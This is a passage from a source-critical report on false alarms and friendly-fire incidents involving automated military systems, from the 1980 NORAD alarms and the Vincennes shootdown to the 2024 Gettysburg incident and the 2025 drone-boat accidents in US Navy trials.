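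The senators are more convincing than GAO on how close the false warnings came to a launch. The order to start engines was meant to protect the bombers from a strike, and senior leaders would have had to make further decisions before any attack. GAO's 1981 report is mostly about how NORAD bought its computers and gives little support for GAO's stronger claim. However, a false warning can start a crisis between governments even if it comes nowhere near causing a launch, and Moscow did react to these warnings. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) presents declassified documents on the Soviet diplomatic response.

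Hart and Goldwater also report that on 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. They noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a stream of false data. People who learn to dismiss false alarms may also dismiss a true one, but the two alarms in June 1980 are too few to tell how often that would happen.

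Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter much the same as the senators. In a once-secret memo that Time described decades later, he warned that the automated parts of the system might again produce misleading indications, but said there was no chance that anyone would take irreversible action on ambiguous computer information.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Far less documentation is available for the most famous false alarm. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives the common version, in which a Soviet system malfunctioned in September 1983 and indicated that US missiles were on their way, and "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped a retaliatory launch. The officer was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre of the Soviet early-warning satellites.

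By the usual account, the system reported one missile from the United States and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The generally accepted explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds reached the satellites at an angle that made it look like the heat of rocket motors, and the software could not tell the two apart. No Soviet investigation report seems to be public, so the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than GAO's work on Patriot or the tests on NORAD's chip.

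Soviet ground radars never detected a missile, which independently confirmed afterwards that the warning was false. But they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, many minutes after launch, and Petrov had to report before then. The Americans in 1980 were better placed because they could check other displays at once.

Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm are known mainly from interviews he began to give in the 1990s. He said that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that he partly followed a gut feeling. Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defences, also described the alarm in public. His account supports the claim that the alarm happened but cannot confirm what Petrov was thinking. No one can check what Petrov's superiors would have done if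 he had reported an attack.

The claim that Petrov alone prevented a launch is therefore too strong. He had no authority to launch missiles. His report would have gone up the chain of command, where people might have waited for the radars or concluded, as he did, that five missiles were too few for a real attack. But they might have done neither, because they were inclined to believe a confident report of an attack. The US intelligence review that The World describes concluded that Soviet leaders then believed the United States was seeking decisive superiority, possibly to strike first.

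### The F-35 at Eielson, 2025

On 28 January 2025 an F-35A fighter crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. The pilot ejected with minor injuries, and the Air Force lost an aircraft worth $196.5 million, according to Aerossurance's *Cold Comfort Conference Call*. An Air Force accident investigation board published its report that August. It describes how water in the hydraulic fluid started a chain of events that ended with the computers operating as if the aircraft were on the ground while it was still flying.

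Computers in the F-35 translate the pilot's stick movements into commands for the control surfaces, using one set of rules (called control laws) in the air and another on the ground. They switch between the two based on sensors in the landing gear that detect whether the legs are carrying the aircraft's weight. This works well on a normal flight, because the legs compress on the runway and extend after take-off.

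Investigators found that about a third of the fluid in the nose gear and the right main gear was water, when there should have been none. In temperatures of about -18°C, the water froze. After take-off the nose gear did not retract properly, and when the pilot lowered it again, the wheel was jammed at an angle to the left.

The pilot worked through the checklists and then spent about 50 minutes on a call with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, while the jet flew near the base. The F-22 pilots had also called the company from the air in 2007, without success. The F-35 pilot made two touch-and-go landings, in which the wheels briefly touch the runway before the aircraft climbs away, to try to straighten the nose wheel. The wheel stayed crooked, and the touchdowns made matters worse by compressing the legs of the main landing gear, which ice stopped from extending fully again.

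After the second attempt, the sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, and the computers switched to the control laws for ground operation. The jet became uncontrollable, and the pilot ejected.

This failure resembles that of the hypothetical pier gun. The sensors correctly detected compressed legs, and the software applied its designers' rule. The rule failed because compressed legs no longer meant that the aircraft was on the ground. Having several sensors offered little protection because ice had affected more than one leg, so readings from more than one sensor were misleading in the same way. A computer that also checked height above the ground might have detected the contradiction, although an extra check can introduce faults of its own.

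Lockheed Martin had warned in a maintenance newsletter in April 2024 that extreme cold could affect these sensors and make the aircraft hard to control. The board concluded that if the people on the call had consulted the newsletter, they would probably have advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of the second touch-and-go. The board also named their decisions as a contributing cause, along with poor handling of the hydraulic fluid. As at Dhahran, someone in the organisation already had the relevant knowledge, but it did not reach the people who needed it in time.

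The chain of physical causes is well supported. The board had the wreckage and the fluid, and another F-35 at the base had a similar icing problem nine days later but landed safely. The board's view of what the engineers would have advised is more speculative, because it depends on how they would have read the newsletter under pressure. Aerossurance also points out that a separate board carries out the Air Force's safety investigation. That board's report stays secret, so the public document may leave out technical findings.

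### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, 2007

In the last case, people settled on a software explanation before an investigation. On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with a computerised mode killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. People still cite it as a robot that turned on its crew.

Early press reports encouraged this reading. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "wildly swinging" computerised gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. The technology site ITWeb reported that the defence force was looking into a possible software glitch, although the force's spokesman assumed a mechanical problem. The Register asked in the subheading of *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007)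 whether a software glitch was to blame. *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*, a post on the blog MountainRunner, quoted a suspicion that the army had rushed the gun's upgrades and taken shortcuts in approving them. The suspicion was a reason to examine the software but not evidence that it had failed.

The defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), describes a much shorter event. According to Lekota, eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, and fired at ground targets up to two kilometres away. The crews had set them to manual mode, in which they aim the gun and clamp the barrels in place. In electric mode, the barrels move within safety limits set in the computer. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others carried on. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way left, along the row,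 and one barrel fired a single burst.

Even the length of that burst is uncertain. Lekota's published text gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, and the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported the same number in an eighth of a second. Firing that many in an eighth of a second would require at least 7,200 rounds a minute from one barrel. A barrel of this type fires about 550 a minute, so 15 to 20 shots would take roughly two seconds. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, attributes a figure of eight shells in two seconds to the minister. No version of the minister's account has the gun firing hundreds of rounds.

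In January 2008 Lekota announced the findings of a military board of inquiry. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Investigators checked all 48 of the army's guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. According to Engelbrecht, the board and the police both ruled out a software glitch and human negligence.

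The mechanical explanation fits the evidence better. The gun was in manual mode, in which the computerised firing limits do not apply, and the damage found in ten guns is physical evidence of a weak part. Nobody seems to have identified a software fault. A sheared pin is probably not the whole explanation, though, because ten guns had sheared pins and only one is known to have swung round. The announcement does not explain why the clamp failed to hold the barrels, or whether the repair a few moments earlier had anything to do with it.

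Richard Young, who ran a defence electronics company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence. His information suggested that the crew had not fitted end-stops, which would have cut the gun's power and kept it from turning outside a set arc. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, raised a similar question about the pins that limit the firing area. If the end-stops were missing, a mechanical failure and a human error would both have contributed, and the board's finding of no negligence would be hard to accept.

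The full report might settle this, but the defence force did not publish it when it was complete, although Lekota had promised that the results would be public. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, told parliament that because the matter was sensitive, the chief of the defence force would brief her on the findings in person if she asked.

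## Air-defence systems that attacked friendly or civilian aircraft

The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to intercept a real missile, but air defences have also fired at aircraft that threatened nobody. In 1988 a US cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner. Patriot batteries shot down a British and a US jet in 2003, and in 2024 another US cruiser shot down a fighter from the aircraft carrier it was protecting.

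### From detection to launch

Before each shot, an air-defence crew and its computers go through roughly the same steps. The radar detects an object, and the computer joins successive detections into a track with a number, position, height and speed. The computer or an operator then classifies the track, for example as an airliner, a fighter or a ballistic missile, by comparing its behaviour with stored criteria or with what the crew expect to see. The system also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. A person, or the computer under supervision, then decides whether to fire.

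In practice the steps overlap. A missing IFF reply may count towards the classification, so one failed transponder (the aircraft unit that sends the reply) can cause errors in two steps. An early mistake also makes later evidence harder to interpret. Missiles carry no IFF equipment, so a crew who already believe that a track is a missile will not be surprised when it doesn't reply.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

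On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a US Navy combat system that uses a powerful radar and computers to track many ships and aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. The ship was fighting small Iranian gunboats at the time, and it launched two missiles at the airliner only about seven minutes after the plane took off.

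Aegis records its data on tape, so the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the crew's reports with the sensor measurements, and the two differed on nearly every important point.

| | Aegis recording | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to about 12,000 feet at launch | Descending towards the ship, below 8,000 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Accelerating, to about 450 knots |
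| IFF reply | A code in Mode 3, which airliners use | A code in Mode 2, which only military aircraft use |

Detection and tracking therefore worked, and the first serious error came at the IFF check. An IFF operator challenges aircraft in a particular area, and the operator on the Vincennes apparently left his equipment pointing at the area around Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on. Military aircraft also used that airport, and the military reply probably came from one of them on the ground. The crew attributed it to the airliner and reported an Iranian F-14 fighter.

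The ship's displays made the next error easier to make. The large screens showed each aircraft as a symbol with a line for its course and speed, but not its height. An operator had to read the height as a number on a small separate screen, and nothing indicated whether it was rising or falling. To work that out during a gun battle, he had to remember the last reading and compare it with the new one. The inquiry recommended putting height on the large screens.

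Track numbers may have caused some of the confusion too. US ships share their tracks over a data link, and two ships that see the same aircraft may give it different numbers. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides numbered it 4131. The computers correctly identified these as the same aircraft and kept 4131. According to a 2001 article on data quality by Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma, the system then gave the number 4474 to a US aircraft far away, which was descending. An operator who typed in 4474 to answer a question from the captain would have received that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

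Fogarty's team put more weight on stress. It thought the first report of an F-14 had led the crew to unconsciously distort later information to fit an attack. Both explanations could be right, since a reused number could explain the false report of descent and the expectation of an attack could explain why so few people questioned it. There is very strong evidence for what the sensors measured, but what each person saw and thought is known largely from their memories.

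An officer on the Vincennes suggested that the track might be a commercial aircraft. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, later wrote that he had judged it to be no threat. Someone on the Vincennes checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. The ship sent warnings by radio, most of them on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive.

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Aegis can launch missiles automatically in one of its modes, but the crew were not using that mode, so a human had to approve any launch. This requirement did not save the airliner because Rogers was relying on a false account of what Aegis had recorded. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has traced part of the problem back to the way the Navy developed the ship's software.

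### Patriot and the British Tornado, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and its allies used Patriot batteries to protect their forces from ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the unclassified summary of a study by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. However, they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, and a British crew died because of this exception.

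At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4 was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of two returning from a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

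The Ministry of Defence's accident summary, quoted in The Register's *Patriot missile*, describes failures at several steps. The Patriot system classified a Tornado descending to land as an anti-radiation missile because the criteria in its computer were very broad, based on the many such missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

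The IFF check failed as well. The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 equipment had passed a ground crew test before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not logged a fault. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the mission. They concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The navigator had apparently checked the switches at the right times, so the crew could have been unaware that the aircraft was not identifying itself.

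The operators supervising the Patriot system had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They followed the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles. The board considered these rules too weak. The operators also did what their instructors had taught them, which was to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they had little practice in recognising false alarms. The board believed that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

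Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot, thought the inquiry had left too much open. He inferred from the summary that the battery's data recorder had not been running. If so, the only evidence that the crew sent a proper IFF challenge is their own word, and the Tornado's equipment may have been working. His objection is fair, because the recordings from the Vincennes contradicted several honest witnesses.

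Postol also doubted that a competent program could confuse the Tornado with an anti-radiation missile. He said that the only such missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about 2,000 feet per second. The Tornado was probably flying at about 800 feet per second, so a computer that measured speed should have been able to tell them apart. The board's finding may explain the confusion, because criteria broad enough to fit every anti-radiation missile in the world, including slow ones, could also fit a descending subsonic jet. The public summary does not list the criteria, so outsiders cannot check this.

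### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, equipment in a US Air Force F-16 warned its pilot that a radar was targeting him. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, according to the US Army's December 2004 statement *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*.

In this case the pilot himself detected a signal, classified its source as hostile and fired. IFF could not help him, because a ground radar does not send a reply identifying itself as friendly. The Patriot side had probably already erred by tracking a friendly jet as a target, although the public documents do not establish this.

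Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, told CBS that the screens showed incoming ballistic missiles that did not exist, and at other times labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. Sometimes the system corrected itself, but once a technician from Raytheon, one of Patriot's manufacturers, ran into the command post and shouted at the crew not to shoot. Riggs is a single witness and not an engineer, but his account suggests that Patriot made many more false identifications than the two that led to the loss of aircraft.

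On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C on its way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The computer had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. This error is harder to understand than the one in the Tornado case, since a ballistic missile follows a steep arc at several times the speed of a jet. One suspected cause is interference between Patriot radars close together, which could have produced a false track near the real aircraft.

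According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer saw the supposed missile and ordered the launchers to "ready" so that the crew could fire if they decided to. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the crew thought they would still have to approve the shot, but the system fired before they could decide.

### What the Defense Science Board found

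The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish exactly why an incident happened, but it identified three general weaknesses. The first was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". This did not surprise the board's members, because Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many exercises, but they were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

Another weakness was that the links between Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft were missing or inadequate, although people tended to assume that these systems shared their tracks and identified them consistently. A battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak connection to its own battalion headquarters. Data from another radar that had followed the Tornado from Iraq could have identified it, but only if the data reached the Patriot crew. Postol asked why the Army had allowed a unit in this position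 to engage anything at all.

The board also criticised the way crews operated Patriot. The process was largely automatic, and operators learned to trust the software. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, later studied this tendency. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot examine every track, but in 2003 there were many friendly aircraft in the sky and very few enemy missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted protected corridors for returning aircraft, so that their safety would not depend entirely on IFF.

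### Why rare errors can make up many of the shots

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (each one flight by one aircraft) during the campaign. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. These figures can support an illustrative calculation but not a measurement of Patriot's reliability.

Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is one wrong shootdown per 20,500. Put another way, 99.995% of sorties ended without a Patriot shooting the aircraft down. But if the nine missiles and the two aircraft were the only things that Patriots engaged, the aircraft made up

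2 / (9 + 2) = 18%

of all engagements, or almost one in five. Both numbers describe the same events. The second is so much larger because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,600 to 1.

More generally, let F be the number of friendly sorties, e the chance that a battery engages a friendly aircraft on a given sortie, M the number of enemy missiles and d the chance that it engages each missile. Then

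friendly share of engagements = (F × e) / (F × e + M × d)

The table keeps F at 41,000 and assumes that the batteries engage every missile, so d is 1.

| Chance of engaging a friendly aircraft, per sortie | Enemy missiles | Friendly aircraft engaged | Friendly share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 20,500 (as in 2003) | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 205,000 | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
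| 1 in 20,500 | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

Even if a system spared 999 of every 1,000 friendly aircraft, most of its targets under these conditions would be friendly. In the last row, the batteries treat friendly aircraft exactly as they did in 2003, but their mistakes are a very small share of the targets because there are hundreds of real missiles. To judge how far to believe an alarm, a crew therefore needs to know roughly how many friends and enemies are in the air, as well as the machine's error rate.

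The Army and the board agree on the 41,000 sorties and the nine missiles. The Army described all nine interceptions as successful, while the board counted eight successes and one probable success. The number of batteries is 54 in the Army's statement and up to 62 in the board's summary, but the calculation does not use this number.

The total of 11 engagements is less certain. One briefing to the board was titled "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", which implies at least 15 volleys. Several batteries may have fired at the same missile, or some may have fired at false tracks. If there were 15 engagements and two hit friendly aircraft, the friendly share falls to 13%.

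Sorties are also a rough measure of exposure, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The board estimated that Patriots had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If each of 60 batteries had seen each of the 41,000 flights, there would have been about 2.5 million observations and one wrong shootdown per 1.2 million. The friendly share of engagements would still be 18%, because it does not depend on the count of aircraft that nobody shot at.

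Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. Under a standard statistical model for rare, independent events, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 170,000 to one in 6,000. The shootdowns may not have been independent, because the batteries shared software and many aircraft shared the same type of IFF. The calculation also leaves out false alarms that did not lead to a shootdown. If Riggs was right about the false tracks on the screens, a larger share of alarms than of engagements was wrong.

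### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had been firing drones and missiles at ships there for more than a year. In the early hours of 22 December, as US aircraft returned from a night of operations, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two of the Truman's F/A-18F Super Hornets.

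The two people in the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the launch and assumed the target was a Houthi drone. Then the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. The crew of the second jet considered ejecting but accelerated instead. The missile fired at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind their jet after its motor burned out. The ship's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times.

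The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Investigators found problems at nearly every step before the launch. The Gettysburg had restricted its main radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems. The poor coverage left the ship less time to watch the returning jets.

Friendly aircraft also report their own positions over Link 16, a data network that connects US ships and aircraft. Its performance on the Gettysburg had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, and it had gone down for about three hours that evening. IFF performed worse. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a list of intermittent failures, including old IFF data that stayed on the screen and replies that the system did not match to tracks from other ships. The sailors on duty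 did not know that IFF was not working, because earlier reports of the trouble had not been properly passed up the chain of command.

Because of these failures, the Super Hornets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Observers on the ship thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the Houthis had just attacked with drones and cruise missiles. Sailors in the combat information centre, the compartment from which a warship's crew fight, concluded that the unknown tracks were anti-ship cruise missiles. The centre was also in the middle of a shift change, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

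The crew had other evidence that could have corrected the picture, but they were poorly prepared to use it. The Gettysburg had joined the carrier in the Red Sea only days earlier and had operated with the group on seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days. The crew had not helped plan that night's strikes, and many in the combat information centre did not know when or by what route the jets would return.

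No one quickly stopped the attack either. At 11:25 p.m. UTC, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet. The delay mattered more for the third jet, which was safe only because the ship's crew had not yet fired at it.

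### The Navy's summary and the captain's responsibility

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public account, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes human causes. It cites a lack of joint training, strike-group cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so someone who read only this account would reasonably conclude that the equipment had worked.

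Officials gave reporters a different account on the day of the release. One said that the problem with IFF was not confined to cruisers but existed "across the board". Another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. More than 30 warships had been fighting in the region, and the fixes covered flaws that other crews had found, so that sum does not show how much the software contributed to the shootdown. The statement about IFF is better evidence, because the official linked it to the Gettysburg.

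The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but the same article lists malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the early-warning aircraft's radar. The first statement may mean only that the missiles and launchers worked normally. The Gettysburg's missiles went where the crew sent them, but the information that led the crew to fire was faulty.

Investigators held the ship's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, responsible. They found that his decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" and that he could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty systems and the poorly prepared crew. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025.

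This finding is defensible, since a captain who knows that his IFF is unreliable should give much less weight to a missing reply. But it is not clear how much he knew that night. The investigators wrote that his awareness of the situation was low, that his team could not help him recover it, and that some earlier decisions that constrained him were beyond his control. Air Force Times also quotes them as citing an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The crew trusted the equipment too much, partly because people who knew about the faults had not made sure the watch knew.

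Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group from worn equipment and limited practice. His view fits the evidence better than the Navy's summary or the case for blaming only the captain. More training might have led someone to ask whether the tracks were returning jets, but a well-trained crew would still have had faulty IFF.

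The Gettysburg and the Vincennes had the same combat system, and on both ships a person decided to fire, but different errors led to those decisions. In 1988 the Vincennes's sensors measured the aircraft's altitude and speed correctly, but the crew misreported them. In 2024 the Gettysburg's equipment gave the crew an incomplete picture, and they filled the gaps with the threat they expected.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

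On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down the jets during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks.

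Many people took "air defenses" to mean missiles fired from the ground and suspected Kuwait's Patriots, a natural guess after 2003. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (2026) said that the "general consensus" blamed a Patriot, and connected the losses to the debate over fully automated weapons. It acknowledged that the cause might never become public and mentioned a report that blamed a fighter instead, but still used the case to warn about AI.

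In that competing report, a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles at the American jets, as The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) recounts. A second official said that Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before. By 3 March, people familiar with the matter were telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. Central Command had not specified a ground system, and a fighter on patrol is also part of a country's air defences.

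The limited physical evidence suggests that the F/A-18 was responsible. One video shows an F-15E spinning down with fire at its tail and both vertical fins missing. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested that their aircraft were hit from behind, probably by heat-seeking missiles with small warheads. A later video appears to show the F/A-18 and a burning F-15E close together. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes this footage as probably genuine but unverified.

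If a pilot did shoot down all three jets at close range, the obvious comparison is with a 1994 incident over northern Iraq, not with Patriot. Two US F-15 pilots visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. People misidentify aircraft by sight too, so a count of automated systems' errors means little without a comparable count for crews who work without them.

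It is too early to blame the Kuwaiti pilot alone. A former F/A-18 pilot told The War Zone that he could hardly imagine making this mistake three times, and that the least implausible explanation was a procedural error, with ground controllers directing the pilot to the wrong aircraft. If that happened, the controllers may have been relying on incorrect radar or IFF data, in which case automated equipment would have contributed to the error. No final finding appears to be public. On 5 October 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire, without naming the weapon or the cause.

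## Reports from trials and combat: drone boats, a self-targeting drone and an AI-assisted intelligence report

Journalists supply most of what the public knows about the newest failures of uncrewed craft and military AI, as they do for the F-15Es lost over Kuwait. Many of their sources asked for anonymity, and any official findings are only a few sentences long. In June 2025, during a US Navy trial, an uncrewed boat capsized the boat towing it, and a few weeks later one drone boat ran into another. In spring 2026, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. That July, a Russian drone that reportedly chose its own target killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

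### The towboat at Channel Islands Harbor, June 2025

The boat trials off California were part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme to buy thousands of air and sea drones and software to control them. It began in 2023 and had a deadline of August 2025. On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing uncrewed craft out of Channel Islands Harbor when one of the craft overturned the boat ahead of it and threw the captain into the water. Another boat picked him up, and he declined medical attention.

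DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that, according to a preliminary investigation, an "inadvertent command" turned on the unmanned craft's engine. The craft then accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction, and would not confirm the type of craft. DefenseScoop's sources initially suggested it was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat built by BlackSea Technologies, and Reuters later reported that it was a BlackSea vessel.

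The journalist Katrina Manson gives a much fuller account in her book *Project Maven*. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reprints the passage. According to Manson, the trial was meant to test software more than boats. The companies L3Harris and Anduril had each written a system that let a GARC run by itself. The tow began with the drone boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off, and the plan was to turn that mode on only when they were well out to sea.

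A drone boat with L3Harris's software was under tow when it lurched forward. Its autonomy mode had come on, which required it to stay 80 metres away from every other object. Still attached by the rope, it sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control of it. After the towboat capsized, the drone turned back and came towards it at speed. A second captain steered his boat between them, and the crew of a third boat pulled the first captain out of the water, all within three minutes.

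Manson reports that a safety investigation traced the incident to an operator on the dock, who had mistakenly sent a remote command that disabled a safety lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomy mode.

The accident probably began with the wrong command, but that doesn't fully explain it. Removing a lock normally allows something to happen without making it happen, so something else must have switched the autonomy mode on. Manson writes only that it had "somehow turned on". Perhaps the same command both removed the lock and switched the mode on, or the software was set to start as soon as the lock was off.

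The 80-metre rule may explain the boat's wild behaviour. The rule is a sensible way to avoid collisions on the open sea, but in a marina, with a towboat on a short rope and other craft nearby, a boat may have no position that satisfies it. A boat that steers away from the vessel it is tied to will swing round in arcs, much as this one did. As with the pier gun, the software may have correctly applied a rule that made no sense in that place. This is only an inference, and it does not explain why the drone headed back towards the overturned towboat, since the rule should have driven it away.

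The software problem endangered a person because the test put a man in a small boat tied to a craft whose engine could start, with no switch to stop it. The organisers later fitted a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its current mode prominently, which suggests they saw these as the weak points. Before that, a wrong command could apparently take effect with no obvious sign to anyone on the water that the boat was now steering itself.

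L3Harris told Manson that the operator did not work for the company and told Reuters that it stood behind the safety of its product. The first statement may well be true, but it does not explain why a single mistake on the dock could set a towed boat in motion.

### The collision between two drone boats, July 2025

The next accident happened during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best uncrewed boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. Two competing companies, BlackSea and Saronic, had each built one of the boats.

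There is little doubt that the collision happened. Reuters obtained videos of it, matched the landscape to known terrain and read the name GARC-096 on one of the hulls, and two of its sources confirmed that the footage was real. The cause is much less certain, because the videos show that the moving boat did not avoid the stalled one, but not whether its sensors missed the obstacle, its software misjudged it or a person was steering.

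The best available explanation comes from one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, who told Reuters that the June and July accidents both resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. The statement covers both accidents together, so it is hard to tell which part applies to which. The explanation is plausible because when one company builds a boat and another writes the software that steers it, each product may meet its own specification while the two still fail to exchange signals correctly.

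After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, two people told Reuters. The Pentagon did not explain the decision. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that L3Harris's software caused the collision.

Trials are meant to expose faults, which is a fair defence of the programme. The Pentagon described its approach as "competitive and iterative", and the new button and display are the kind of improvement that testing should produce. Manson also writes that the people behind Replicator were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The defence is weaker because BlackSea was already building dozens of GARCs a month, so any fault the trials uncovered might also be present in many finished boats.

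### The drone over Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One hit the wall of a nearby apartment building and exploded close to people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student who had tried to run from it, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

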